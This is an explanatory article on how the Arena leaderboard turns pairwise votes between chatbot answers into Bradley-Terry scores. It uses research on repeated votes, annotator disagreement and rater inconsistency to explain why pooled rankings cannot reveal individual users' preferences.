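# What pooled preference leaderboards hide about individual users

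## How votes between two answers become one ranking

Arena is a public website where people compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into one score per model and ranks the models by score on a leaderboard. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena ranks when they launch a model, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026).

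A pooled leaderboard combines all votes, regardless of who cast them. This is roughly the right calculation for a laboratory that wants to know which of two models the public prefers. But someone choosing a model for their own work wants to know which will give *them* better answers, and they can rely on the pooled ranking for that only to the extent that people want the same things from an answer.

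The project began as Chatbot Arena at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. LMSYS, the research collective that ran it, moved it to its own website in September 2024 so that it could "graduate and stand on its own" (*Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The founders formed a company in April 2025 that traded as LMArena, and in January 2026 it announced its present name, Arena.

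In January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people. By June 2026 it had more than 82 million votes and over 10 million visitors a month, according to the company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*. The later total includes votes on images, video and web pages as well as text. UA.News reports in *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in its latest funding round.

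Laboratories pay Arena for detailed analyses of how voters respond to their models. They also put unreleased models on the site under codenames to see how much people like them. Arena tells voters in its *FAQ* that their feedback can directly influence which models move forward, so the pooled preference may also affect people who have never voted. What pooling leaves out is a separate problem from whether laboratories gain an unfair advantage by testing many private variants, and from whether removing a few votes can reorder the top of the table.

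### What a voter does

Voters on Arena write their own prompts, which can be about anything and in any language, and the site sends each prompt to two anonymous models. After reading both answers, the voter picks A, B, "tie" or "both are bad", or continues the conversation until they can pick a winner. The site then reveals the models' names. Only votes cast before the reveal count towards the ranking. Visitors can also choose the two models themselves in a separate mode, but Arena leaves those votes out of the ranking.

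*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' description of the system, explains why the site asks voters to compare two answers instead of marking each out of ten. A large crowd of strangers is hard to hold to one grading scale, but anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. However, a vote doesn't record how much the voter preferred the winner, so someone who found answer B useless and someone who found it slightly too long cast the same vote.

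### From votes to scores

The simplest summary of the votes is the pooled win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins when all users' votes are counted together. In the data that Chiang and colleagues published, GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's best model, won 68% of its 2,564 comparisons with an older version of GPT-4.

Win rates alone rank models poorly because models do not all face the same opponents. Arena deliberately shows closely matched pairs more often, because extra votes are most useful there. A strong model therefore faces strong opponents and loses more often than it would against random opponents. Some pairs are rarely compared. The same data contain 3,053 comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 2.1, but only 30 between Google's Gemini Pro and Meta's Llama-2-13B.

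Arena's solution is the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 for experiments with paired comparisons. It gives each language model *i* a single number, its strength b_i, and assumes that the chance of *i* beating *j* depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(-(b_i - b_j)))

Equal strengths give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. Adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change the probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary.

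The formula also implies that odds multiply along a chain of opponents, so Arena can compare models that have rarely been paired. GPT-4-Turbo beat the older GPT-4 68% of the time, odds of about 2.1 to 1. The older GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 59% of the time, odds of about 1.4 to 1. Multiplying the two gives GPT-4-Turbo odds of about 3.1 to 1 against Claude 2.1, or a win rate of 75%. Its actual win rate was 76%. The formula fits well, at least for these three models, which had thousands of votes for each pairing.

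A computer fits the whole table at once by searching for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. For each vote, h is 1 if *i* won and 0 if *j* won, and p is the probability from the formula. The program finds the strengths that minimize the sum of -(h log p + (1 - h) log(1 - p)) over all votes. Each vote is weighted to correct for how often Arena showed that pair, but the sum has no term for the person who voted.

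Chiang and colleagues calculate the margin of error with a method that stays valid in large samples even if real votes follow the formula only approximately.

### What a gap in points is worth

Arena's published scores look like chess ratings, for historical reasons. At first the site used the Elo system from chess, which updates a player's rating after every game and so gives recent games more weight. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) set out the reasons for dropping it. A chess player improves or declines, while most language models stay the same from one vote to the next, so the order of the votes should not matter. The chess scale survived the change. On it, a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and multiplying a Bradley-Terry strength by about 174 converts it into points. For scores R_i and R_j the formula becomes:

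P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + 10^(-(R_i - R_j)/400))

Applied to decided votes, those that name a winner, it gives these figures:

| Gap in points | Higher model wins | Lower model wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 48.6% |
| 30 | 54.3% | 45.7% |
| 100 | 64.0% | 36.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% | 24.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% | 9.1% |

A model rated 100 points below another still wins 36% of the decided votes between them. If the gap is 10 points, which can separate several places on the leaderboard, the lower model wins close to half.

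The table of sixteen models that LMSYS published in December 2023 shows the size of the rating gaps. GPT-4-Turbo led with 1217 points, and a small model from Perplexity came last with 1016. Under the formula, the last-place model would still win about 24 of every 100 decided votes against the leader. The models in fifth and seventh place were 6 points apart, which corresponds to a win rate of 50.9% for the higher-rated model.

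LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, so a score built on such data includes half of the ties. If two models are 100 points apart and a fifth of their votes are ties, then out of 100 votes the higher-rated model wins 54 outright, the lower-rated model wins 26, and 20 are ties. The lower-rated model therefore wins about a third of the decided votes. The rule also treats a tie between two excellent answers the same as a tie between two bad ones.

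Next to each score, Arena displays the number of votes, a margin of error and a "rank spread", the range of places that the margin allows. Using 213,576 votes, Chiang and colleagues could only place Claude 2.1 between sixth and eighteenth. The margin of error measures uncertainty about the pooled strength, not how far people disagree, and it shrinks as votes accumulate. Ten times as many votes would allow a 100-point gap to be estimated more precisely, but the lower model would still win 36% of the votes between the two.

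A score can also depend on who is voting at the time. In 2023, the March version of GPT-4 had 1201 points on the LMSYS leaderboard and the June version had 1152, although the June version was meant as an update. One of LMSYS's three hypotheses was that the site's users or their prompts had changed between the two periods. The leaderboard alone could not show whether this was the cause, so LMSYS put the March version back online. After 1,000 new votes the older model was still doing well, which makes a change in voters or prompts a less likely explanation in this case.

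### The founders' case for asking a crowd

Most tests of language models consist of fixed questions with known answers. Chiang and colleagues object that such questions can leak into models' training data, which inflates the results, and that much of what people ask a chatbot has no single correct answer. A crowd brings new questions every day. When the founders sorted Arena's prompts by topic, they found about 600 clusters, from poetry to database queries, and the largest held only 1% of them. The prompts came in more than 100 languages, though 77% were in English.

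This variety is an advantage over a fixed test, but it also means a single score averages over very different contests. The founders drew 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4-Turbo judge the answers of an older GPT-4 against those of Llama-2-70B. The older GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python and 53.3% of the time on film recommendations. Somebody who only wants film recommendations would learn little from the average.

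The founders also checked the votes against expert judgment. They randomly chose 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models, Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and showed Berkeley graduate students the prompts and answers without the models' names. The students served as annotators, judging answers to prompts other people had written. They spent three to five minutes on each pair and checked facts with a search engine. Voters and experts agreed in 72.8% to 83.1% of cases, depending on the expert and the pair of models. Two experts agreed in 89.8% of cases for one pair of models and 79.4% for the other. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality, and attribute most of the remaining gap to voters who missed factual errors.

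The agreement figures are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo was by far the strongest of the three models and nearly everyone voted for it most of the time. Against Llama-2-13B, it won 81.2% of the voters' judgments and 89.4% of the first expert's. Two judges who picked at random in those proportions would agree about 75% of the time (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106). The voters and the expert actually agreed 72.8% of the time. In the other three comparisons, agreement was roughly 5 to 12 percentage points above chance. This calculation treats every judgment as a win or a loss, and including ties would lower the chance figure somewhat. Even so, the check is much better evidence that the crowd and the experts agree on which *model* is stronger than that they agree on which *answer* is better.

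Chiang and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the experts mostly to prompts without a ground truth, where either answer can be better depending on the evaluator's preference. They expect the crowd to consist mainly of hobbyists and researchers who like trying out new models. In a later post, the company, then called LMArena, said everyone should be able to contribute because human preferences are "subjective, diverse, and complex".

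Angelopoulos goes further and likens voting on Arena to democracy, because voting is how the site represents people. The analogy is only partly right. Citizens must live under whichever government wins, but a user of language models, who may never have voted on Arena, can choose the model that came fifth. It is hard, though, for users to find out that the fifth model is the one that suits them.

### Scores before anyone has voted

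Since July 2026, Arena has been able to list a new model on the leaderboard before people have voted on it, using a system called AutoEval. AutoEval is built around a reward model, a program trained on millions of past votes that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number estimating how much people will like the answer.

To score a new language model, Arena samples prompts from its live traffic, along with other models' answers to them, and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model scores both answers to each prompt, and a formula turns the difference between the scores into a probability that people would prefer the new model's answer. Arena enters these probabilities as votes, adds the human votes on the other models, and runs its usual ranking calculation. This takes less than an hour. Arena labels the result "AutoEval" until enough human votes have arrived to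 update it.

Arena reports that AutoEval predicts its live rankings very accurately. The company trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released afterwards. The predicted order had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the order from live votes, where 1 is a perfect match. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval picked the higher-ranked one over 90% of the time, and beyond 15 points it always did. With a 10-point gap, the higher-ranked model gets 51.4 of every 100 votes, so AutoEval can usually identify the pooled favourite even when votes are almost evenly split. These are Arena's own figures for a service it has an interest in promoting, but live votes on later models will keep testing them.

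This kind of success doesn't show whether the pooled favourite suits a given person. In the same post, Arena lists the fact that "different users value different qualities" among the difficulties of training the reward model. But as Arena describes it, the model's inputs are a prompt and an answer, so it predicts the same preference for two people who type the same words, even if they would choose different answers.

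## What a pooled win rate cannot tell apart

Suppose model A wins 60% of its comparisons with model B. Very different populations of voters could produce that figure.

Model A could win 60% of votes against model B because of noise, differences in taste, or differences between prompts. If the cause is noise, every vote has a 60% chance of going to A, whoever votes and whatever the prompt, and a person who judged the same two answers again might well choose the other one. If it is taste, 60% of people always prefer A's answer and 40% always prefer B's. If it is the prompts, everyone agrees on which answer is better, but A gives the better answer to 60% of prompts and B to the rest.

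Someone who chooses A because it leads will, on average, get the answer they prefer 60% of the time in all three populations, but the populations differ in how much better that person could do. If the votes are noise, they can't do better, and A is the right choice for everyone. If people differ in taste, some always get the answer they prefer by choosing A and the rest never do, so the rest should use B. If tasks differ, it doesn't matter who is asking, but anyone could get the better answer every time by using A for some prompts and B for others.

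Real voters are presumably a mixture. The founders' comparison of Python games with film recommendations suggests that tasks matter. But the 60% alone doesn't show the proportions.

### How often two votes agree

The three populations differ in how often two votes between A and B agree. If two votes are independent and each has a 60% chance of going to A, both go to A with probability 0.6² = 0.36 and both go to B with probability 0.4² = 0.16, so they agree with probability 0.52.

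| Who casts the two votes | Noise | Taste | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people, same prompt | 52% | 52% | 100% |
| Same person, same prompt | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Same person, different prompts | 52% | 100% | 52% |
| Different people, different prompts | 52% | 52% | 52% |

"Same prompt" here means the same two answers as well, because a language model can answer one prompt differently each time.

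Any two of the first three rows are enough to distinguish the populations. If people judge the same answers twice and contradict themselves 48% of the time, the votes are noise. If strangers always agree about the same answers, the split comes from the task. If one person keeps choosing A across many prompts while another keeps choosing B, their tastes differ. This last check needs a label for each voter but no repeated prompts.

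A site that collects one vote per person, each on a different prompt, can measure only the bottom row, which is 52% under all three explanations. A million more votes would make the 60% more precise but would not help distinguish between them.

The same comparison works when people have different tastes and also vote inconsistently. If everyone votes for their favourite 90% of the time and 62.5% of people favour A, then A's pooled win rate is 60%. Strangers judging the same answers still agree 52% of the time, but people agree with their own earlier vote 82% of the time, and the difference of 30 percentage points comes from taste.

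*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a general version of this for a single question. It scores a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as -1, and defines persistent disagreement as the variance between people's average votes. This variance equals twice the gap between how often two different people disagree and how often one person disagrees with themselves when asked again. It is 0 for the noise population, 0.96 for the taste population, and 0.60 for the 90% mixture.

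With anonymous votes that must name a winner, a 60% result is compatible with any value from 0 to 0.96. If two populations produce the same win rate, every test based on such votes gives the wrong answer at least half the time for one of them. The 60% result could also come from a population in which 20% of people prefer A and the other 80% choose at random because they have no preference. Arena's "tie" and "both are bad" buttons reduce this last ambiguity by letting people say they have no preference, but they don't help separate noise from taste. Saravanan and colleagues also assume many votes on the same question, while Arena rarely has even two.

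### What Arena's data record about voters

In the January 2024 data that LMSYS described, people cast an average of 2.7 votes each. Some must have voted much more often, but even they rarely faced the same choice twice, because fifty models make 1,225 possible pairs and voters write their own prompts.

A newer public release covers votes from April to July 2025. It doesn't identify voters, but it has an identifier for each session, a continuous conversation that can include several votes. LMArena (2025) assumes that the votes in one session generally come from one person discussing one topic. On that assumption, the identifier links some of a person's votes, but around 70% of votes are the first in their session. After each vote, the site also draws two new models and gives both the winning answer as context, so a follow-up vote is a different comparison, partly shaped by the previous vote.

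Researchers also cannot compare different people on the same prompts, because prompts are "almost never reused across pairs", according to *Arena 140K*, Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry for this release. Other researchers have had to recruit annotators to judge shared answers. A smaller release from 2023 does label its voters.

The missing identities limit what anyone can conclude from the 2025 votes. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) treat each vote as a separate "user". They report that 72% of decided votes cancel out against opposing votes on the same two models, and argue that this apparent noise comes from groups with coherent but conflicting preferences.

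Cancellation is weak evidence for this. If A beats B by 60 votes to 40, the 40 votes for B cancel 40 of the votes for A, so 80% of the votes cancel, even if every vote is noise. An average split of 64 to 36 would produce the 72%. Moondra and colleagues have stronger evidence from sorting the votes by language, which can reveal differences between groups without identifying anyone. But they acknowledge that, without voter identity, they cannot separate differences between users from noise in one user's votes.

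### How many repeated votes an average needs

The lack of repeated votes is a problem even for someone who only cares about the average user. One natural aim for a leaderboard is to rank models by average utility, which is how much people benefit from each model on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that if each person votes only once, no voting rule can guarantee finding the model with the highest average utility, however many people vote.

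They give each person *i* a utility u_i between 0 and 1 for every model, and let people vote according to their own Bradley-Terry formula:

P(i prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-β(u_i(A) - u_i(B))))

β measures how reliably people vote for the model that is better for them. At β = 5, someone with a utility of 1 for A and 0 for B votes for A 99.3% of the time. Even at this β, for any voting rule there is some population in which the best model's average utility is at least 2.5 times that of the model the rule picks. This is a worst case, and it doesn't show that Arena's ranking is close to that bad.

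With one vote per person, a population for which A is better on average can look identical to one for which B is better. Suppose β is still 5 and everyone votes for A 60% of the time. By the formula, A is better for each person by 0.08. Now suppose instead that 80% of people vote for A 75% of the time, and the other 20% vote for A only 1% of the time. The pooled win rate is again 60%, but A is better by 0.22 for the large group and worse by 0.92 for the small one, so B is very slightly better on average. Two votes per person on the same comparison would distinguish these populations, because a person's two votes agree 52% of the time in the first and about 70% of the time in the second.

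Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many repeats are enough. In their model, a person's utility can also vary by task. They draw a person and a task at random, choose two models, and collect *d* independent votes from that person on that comparison. Then they do the same with new people and tasks. They aim to rank the models by average utility over all people and tasks, and Δ is the smallest gap between any two models' averages.

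The paper's main theorem is that the number of repeats must grow in proportion to log(1/Δ), and that this rate is enough. If a person chooses A with probability p, the chance of any particular sequence of d votes is a polynomial in p of degree at most d. From the votes we can therefore learn only the population averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d. With one vote per person, we learn only the average of p, which is the pooled win rate. The utility gap is proportional to log(p/(1-p)), which is not a polynomial, but polynomials approximate it with an error that shrinks exponentially as their degree rises, so a few extra repeats reduce the error a lot.

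The obvious method, averaging estimates of each person's utility gap, does much worse. It needs on the order of 1/Δ² repeats because it cuts off estimates outside the possible range, which biases the estimates for people with extreme preferences. Adding more people doesn't remove this bias.

The theorem gives a growth rate rather than a fixed number of votes, because the number depends heavily on β. The error bound for one of the better methods gives some idea of the scale. At β = 1, where people choose rather erratically, 17 repeats are enough for a gap of 0.015 and 23 are enough for a gap of 0.0015. At β = 5, under the same bound, a gap of 0.015 takes nearly 600 repeats. These are worst-case guarantees, and many populations would need fewer.

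Aiyer and Shao also describe a randomized method that takes only one or two votes from most people and many from a few, then gives the longer sequences extra weight to compensate. The average number of votes per person stays constant however small Δ becomes. In simulations with five models, it was between 1 and 2.24.

Arena's 2.7 votes per person were on different prompts and mostly different models, so almost none of them count as repeats. Asking people to vote again on the same two answers may not solve this, because the theorem assumes that each vote is an independent draw and people may remember what they chose. Aiyer and Shao ran a test based on Arena data, but they built its utilities from 30 clusters of prompts, so it reflects differences between tasks, not measured differences between voters.

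The formula also treats a consistent preference as a strong one. Someone who always picks the slightly shorter of two good answers would appear to benefit enormously from the shorter length.

Even a correct average ranking would not show what any one person prefers. It takes about 100 votes from one person to tell whether they choose A 60% of the time or 50%, if the two figures must be two standard errors apart.

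### Where one score per model fails

Votes can contradict the assumption that each model needs only one score, even when the voters are anonymous. That assumption implies the product rule, under which the odds that A beats C equal the odds that A beats B multiplied by the odds that B beats C. The rule is the two-option case of R. D. Luce's 1959 choice axiom, under which the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available.

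Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the product rule on 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. They expected the rule to fail for closely related models, such as two versions of the same model. People comparing such models must judge by the few details that differ, so the better one should win more often than the scores imply.

Before looking at any votes, they labelled each pair of models by how closely related the two were. For each kind of pair, they then estimated the multiplier on the score gap that best fit the votes, with the multiplier for unrelated models set to 1.

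| Pair of models | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Same laboratory, different generations | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. For example, Meta's Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of the 7,797 decided votes between it and the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against other models implied 60.3%.

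The multipliers remained above 1 when Bakshi and colleagues restricted the data to English prompts or gave each model a separate score for each week. Counting ties as half a win, as Arena does, lowers them to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. The 2025 release shows the same pattern, but with far fewer votes. The leaderboard is hardly affected, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. Correcting for the relationships moved no model by more than three places. The error matters more to someone deciding whether to pay for the larger of two sibling models, because they would underestimate how often people prefer it.

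The failure looks like evidence that voters' tastes differ, and such differences could cause it. Suppose a lab makes a large and a small model with the same distinctive style, which half of voters love and half dislike. Everyone prefers the large model to the small one by the same amount, and the large model wins 73% of their direct comparisons. Against a rival from another lab, the large model wins 95% of votes from people who love the style and 27% from people who dislike it, or 61% overall. The small model wins 88% and 12%, or 50% overall. Based on these results, the large model should beat the small one only 61% of the time. Disagreement about the style pulls both models' results against the rival towards 50%, but doesn't affect their direct comparisons because both models share the style.

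But the same pattern could arise if all voters had identical tastes. Two similar answers share most of the features that might sway a voter on a given occasion, so small differences in quality decide more of the votes. Consistent with this, pairs of models with more similarly worded answers had more lopsided votes. Once Bakshi and colleagues accounted for wording, knowing how the models were related added almost nothing in the 2025 data, though it still helped in the 2024 data. Neither result rules out differences in taste, because models with similar wording are also likely to share whatever qualities voters disagree about.

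Tasks are a third possible cause, since related models tend to do well and badly on the same prompts. Allowing scores to vary across 20 topics did not remove the effect, but prompts within a topic can still differ a lot.

Bakshi and colleagues examined this more closely by having four language models choose between two or three answers to each of 200 Arena prompts, which also let them test the full axiom. Adding a near-copy of one answer took votes mostly from the answer it copied. This raised the other answer's odds against the copied one by about 10% compared with adding an unrelated answer. When they compared choices within the same prompt, the increase fell to about 3%, and the margin of error included zero. At least for these model judges, part of the axiom's apparent failure may have come from pooling different prompts.

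Bakshi and colleagues say that Arena's data on human voters cannot distinguish the similarity of two answers from differences in how voters value qualities that related models share. Labels showing which voter cast each vote would help. If taste were the cause, people who chose the large model over the rival would also tend to choose the small model over the same rival, even on unrelated prompts. If all voters had identical tastes, a voter's first choice would not predict the second.

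## How often people disagree about the same two answers, and how much of it is noise

Arena almost never shows two people the same pair of answers, so the best evidence on disagreement comes from datasets that companies and research institutes build to train language models, where several annotators judge the same two answers to the same prompt. Dataset makers usually combine these judgments into one verdict and publish only that. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined and released the individual judgments from two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

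MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four annotators compared each pair, chose the answer they preferred or called a tie, and marked whether the winner was significantly or only slightly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators for each. Its annotators scored each answer separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues count a difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

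A pair of answers counts as a diverging preference if annotators picked opposite winners and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators on both sides had significant preferences in 11% of the MultiPref pairs and 15% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

These shares depend on how many people judge each pair, because each extra annotator is another person who might disagree. If each annotator has an 88% chance of choosing the more popular answer, two annotators will disagree on 21% of pairs, and at least one of four will disagree with the others on 40%. So the 39% in MultiPref doesn't mean that 39% of people reject the majority's choice.

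Cohen's kappa avoids this problem by comparing annotators two at a time, and it also corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement)/(1 - chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if two people always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. It is slightly below 0 for one of the founders' comparisons of voters with an expert, because they agreed slightly less often than chance would predict. Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when most verdicts fall in the same category. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) credits this paradox to Feinstein and Cicchetti.

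Zhang and colleagues use weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two judgments. On MultiPref's five-point scale, "A significantly better" and "B significantly better" are four steps apart, so that disagreement counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one step. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which means the average penalty was 73% of what chance would produce in MultiPref and 61% in HelpSteer2. Annotators agreed more than they would by chance, but one annotator's verdict was a poor guide to another's.

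### What annotators seem to disagree about

To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 random diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they could apply the categories consistently.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
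| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| A claim that the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |

A pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%.

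One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first answer lists factors to consider in 356 words, while the second takes 53 words and amounts to "it depends". People could easily disagree about which is better. A HelpSteer2 prompt tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer describes the server's qualities in the first person, and the other displays the program's command prompt and asks for the next instruction. The user could have wanted either.

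Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. By their count, more than 75% of the disagreements involve factors such as length, technical level or an unclear prompt. They object to the standard practice of training on the majority's choice and treating disagreement as noise.

Treating disagreement as noise is still common. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) classes 39% of the human labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of preference data from Anthropic, as probable noise. A label flagged by a statistical filter could be a mistake, but it could also come from someone with unusual taste.

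The taxonomy helps show what people could reasonably disagree about, but it is weaker evidence of what caused any particular split. When two coders had to name exactly the same causes, their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. In a sample of 50, a figure of 38% also has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

A larger problem is that the coders could see that two answers differed in length, but not whether length changed anyone's choice. Most pairs of answers differ somewhat in length, so it would help to code pairs on which annotators agreed as well. If those pairs differed in length just as often, length would explain little of the disagreement.

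Even when people have a sensible reason to disagree, their disagreement may not be stable. Someone with no firm view on length may prefer the long necklace answer on Monday and the short one on Thursday. Neither choice is a mistake, but the variation is noise for a leaderboard's purposes, because knowing Monday's choice wouldn't help anyone pick a model for that person. Disagreement can also come from an unclear task rather than a difference in taste. Two people may disagree about the PostgreSQL answers only because they guessed differently about what the user wanted.

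Zhang and colleagues also tested reward models, the kind of program Arena's AutoEval uses to predict votes. They trained one to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores from the annotators' combined verdicts. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when their preferences diverged, and 0.86 when most called a tie. A developer who saw only these scores would have trouble telling a divided pair from one with a mild consensus.

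### Opposite winners and an identical ranking

Two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts who had passed a screening annotated each pair in MultiPref. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) uses this split to test whether the choice of annotators changes the results. It is a preprint by an independent researcher, who plans to release the code once a journal or conference accepts the paper, so its figures deserve more caution than those of Zhang and colleagues.

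Jha reduces each judgment to A, B or tie. Two experts judging the same pair of answers chose different labels 50.1% of the time. With only two people in each group, a rule for resolving disagreements would determine about half of the experts' verdicts. To avoid this, Jha's main analysis keeps only the 2,885 of the 10,461 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other.

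The experts and crowdworkers gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these comparisons and picked opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265. Yet both groups' judgments produced the same ranking of the six models in the dataset.

MT-Bench, an older set of test questions with published human votes, gave a similar result. The people who built it and the experts they recruited picked opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 comparisons, and the two groups again ranked six models in the same order.

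The ranking stays the same because reversals in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose the crowdworkers prefer model A to model B in 600 of 1,000 comparisons, and the experts reverse 92 of the 1,000 verdicts. If 50 change from A to B and 42 from B to A, A still wins 592. If all 92 changed from A to B, A would win only 508 and the two models would be nearly level.

In MultiPref, switching from experts to crowdworkers changed each model's win rate by between -2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Most adjacent models in the ranking were far enough apart to keep their order. The closest two were 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates they had a 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha repeatedly drew random samples of the comparisons and recalculated both rankings, at least one model changed place in 28% of the samples.

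A longer leaderboard has smaller gaps between models, so Jha also estimates how the same changes in win rates would affect a ranking of more models, spread evenly over the same range. The estimated chance that at least one model changes place rises from 0.28 with six models to 0.86 with ten and 0.9997 with twenty, and Arena ranks many more than twenty.

Changes of place matter less than those probabilities suggest. With twenty evenly spaced models, neighbours are only 1.1 percentage points apart, so a user who picks the wrong one of two neighbours loses very little on average. Part of the change is also sampling error. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons. Given how often verdicts reversed in the full dataset, two groups with identical tastes would still produce win rates about 1 percentage point apart. The typical difference between the experts and crowdworkers is 1.9 points. Arena's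 much larger number of votes would remove most of this error. But Jha points out that real leaderboards bunch models more tightly than even spacing does, which makes changes of place more likely.

The 9.2% is likewise compatible with experts and crowdworkers having the same tastes. Ignoring ties, suppose each pair has one answer that every annotator, expert or not, has an 82% chance of choosing. Two experts will both choose that answer 67% of the time and both choose the other 3% of the time, as will two crowdworkers. When the two experts agree with each other and the two crowdworkers do too, the groups will pick opposite winners about 9% of the time by chance.

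Jha has some evidence that the groups differ by more than chance. Three language models judged a sample of the same pairs, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts. When the two groups disagreed, one model matched the crowdworkers 46.3% of the time and the experts 34.0%. If the groups differed only by chance, it should have matched both about equally often. Jha could not explain the pattern and withdrew an early attempt to attribute it to noisy labels.

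### How often people repeat their own choice

Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers, and Jha compared groups of people. Neither approach measures how often the same person would make the same choice again.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, suggest treating disagreement as noise in tasks with one correct answer, such as counting words, and as useful information in tasks that depend on beliefs and experience. But they warn that people also make slips and have lapses of attention in subjective tasks. Researchers can measure how much of a given split is noise by asking the same people again, since the type of task alone doesn't show it.

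The most relevant repeat test comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studied whether people like chatbot answers that draw on personal information about them. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

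They picked the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%), compared with the 50% a coin toss would give. They picked the original winner again 73.9% of the time (34 of 46) when they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% of the time (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better".

The gap between strong and slight preferences is expected, but with so few judgments it could be due to chance. The figure for slight preferences has a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points, even before accounting for the fact that all the data came from only ten people. Participants could also choose "about the same", so some preferences that weren't repeated may have faded rather than reversed. Even so, people did not repeat about a quarter of the choices they had called clear, which is a lot of noise for judgments about their own questions.

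Larger datasets contain accidental repeats. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a dataset in which participants talk to chatbots and score the answers on a 100-point scale. They found 683 pairs in which the same person had separately scored nearly identical answers to nearly identical prompts. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

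Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 of the 136 inconsistent cases, in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They judged 25 of these to be "non-attitudes", a term from survey research for responses by people who have no real opinion. For example, one person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed another 14 as preferences formed on the spot. In one of these, someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model once at 87 and once at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

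The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the 44 cases, but Ghafouri and colleagues chose those cases because they were inconsistent. The 25 are less than 4% of the 683 pairs, so the result does not mean that most preference votes reflect no real preference. Scores can also change without changing a choice. Someone in a bad mood may score both answers 20 points lower and still prefer the same one.

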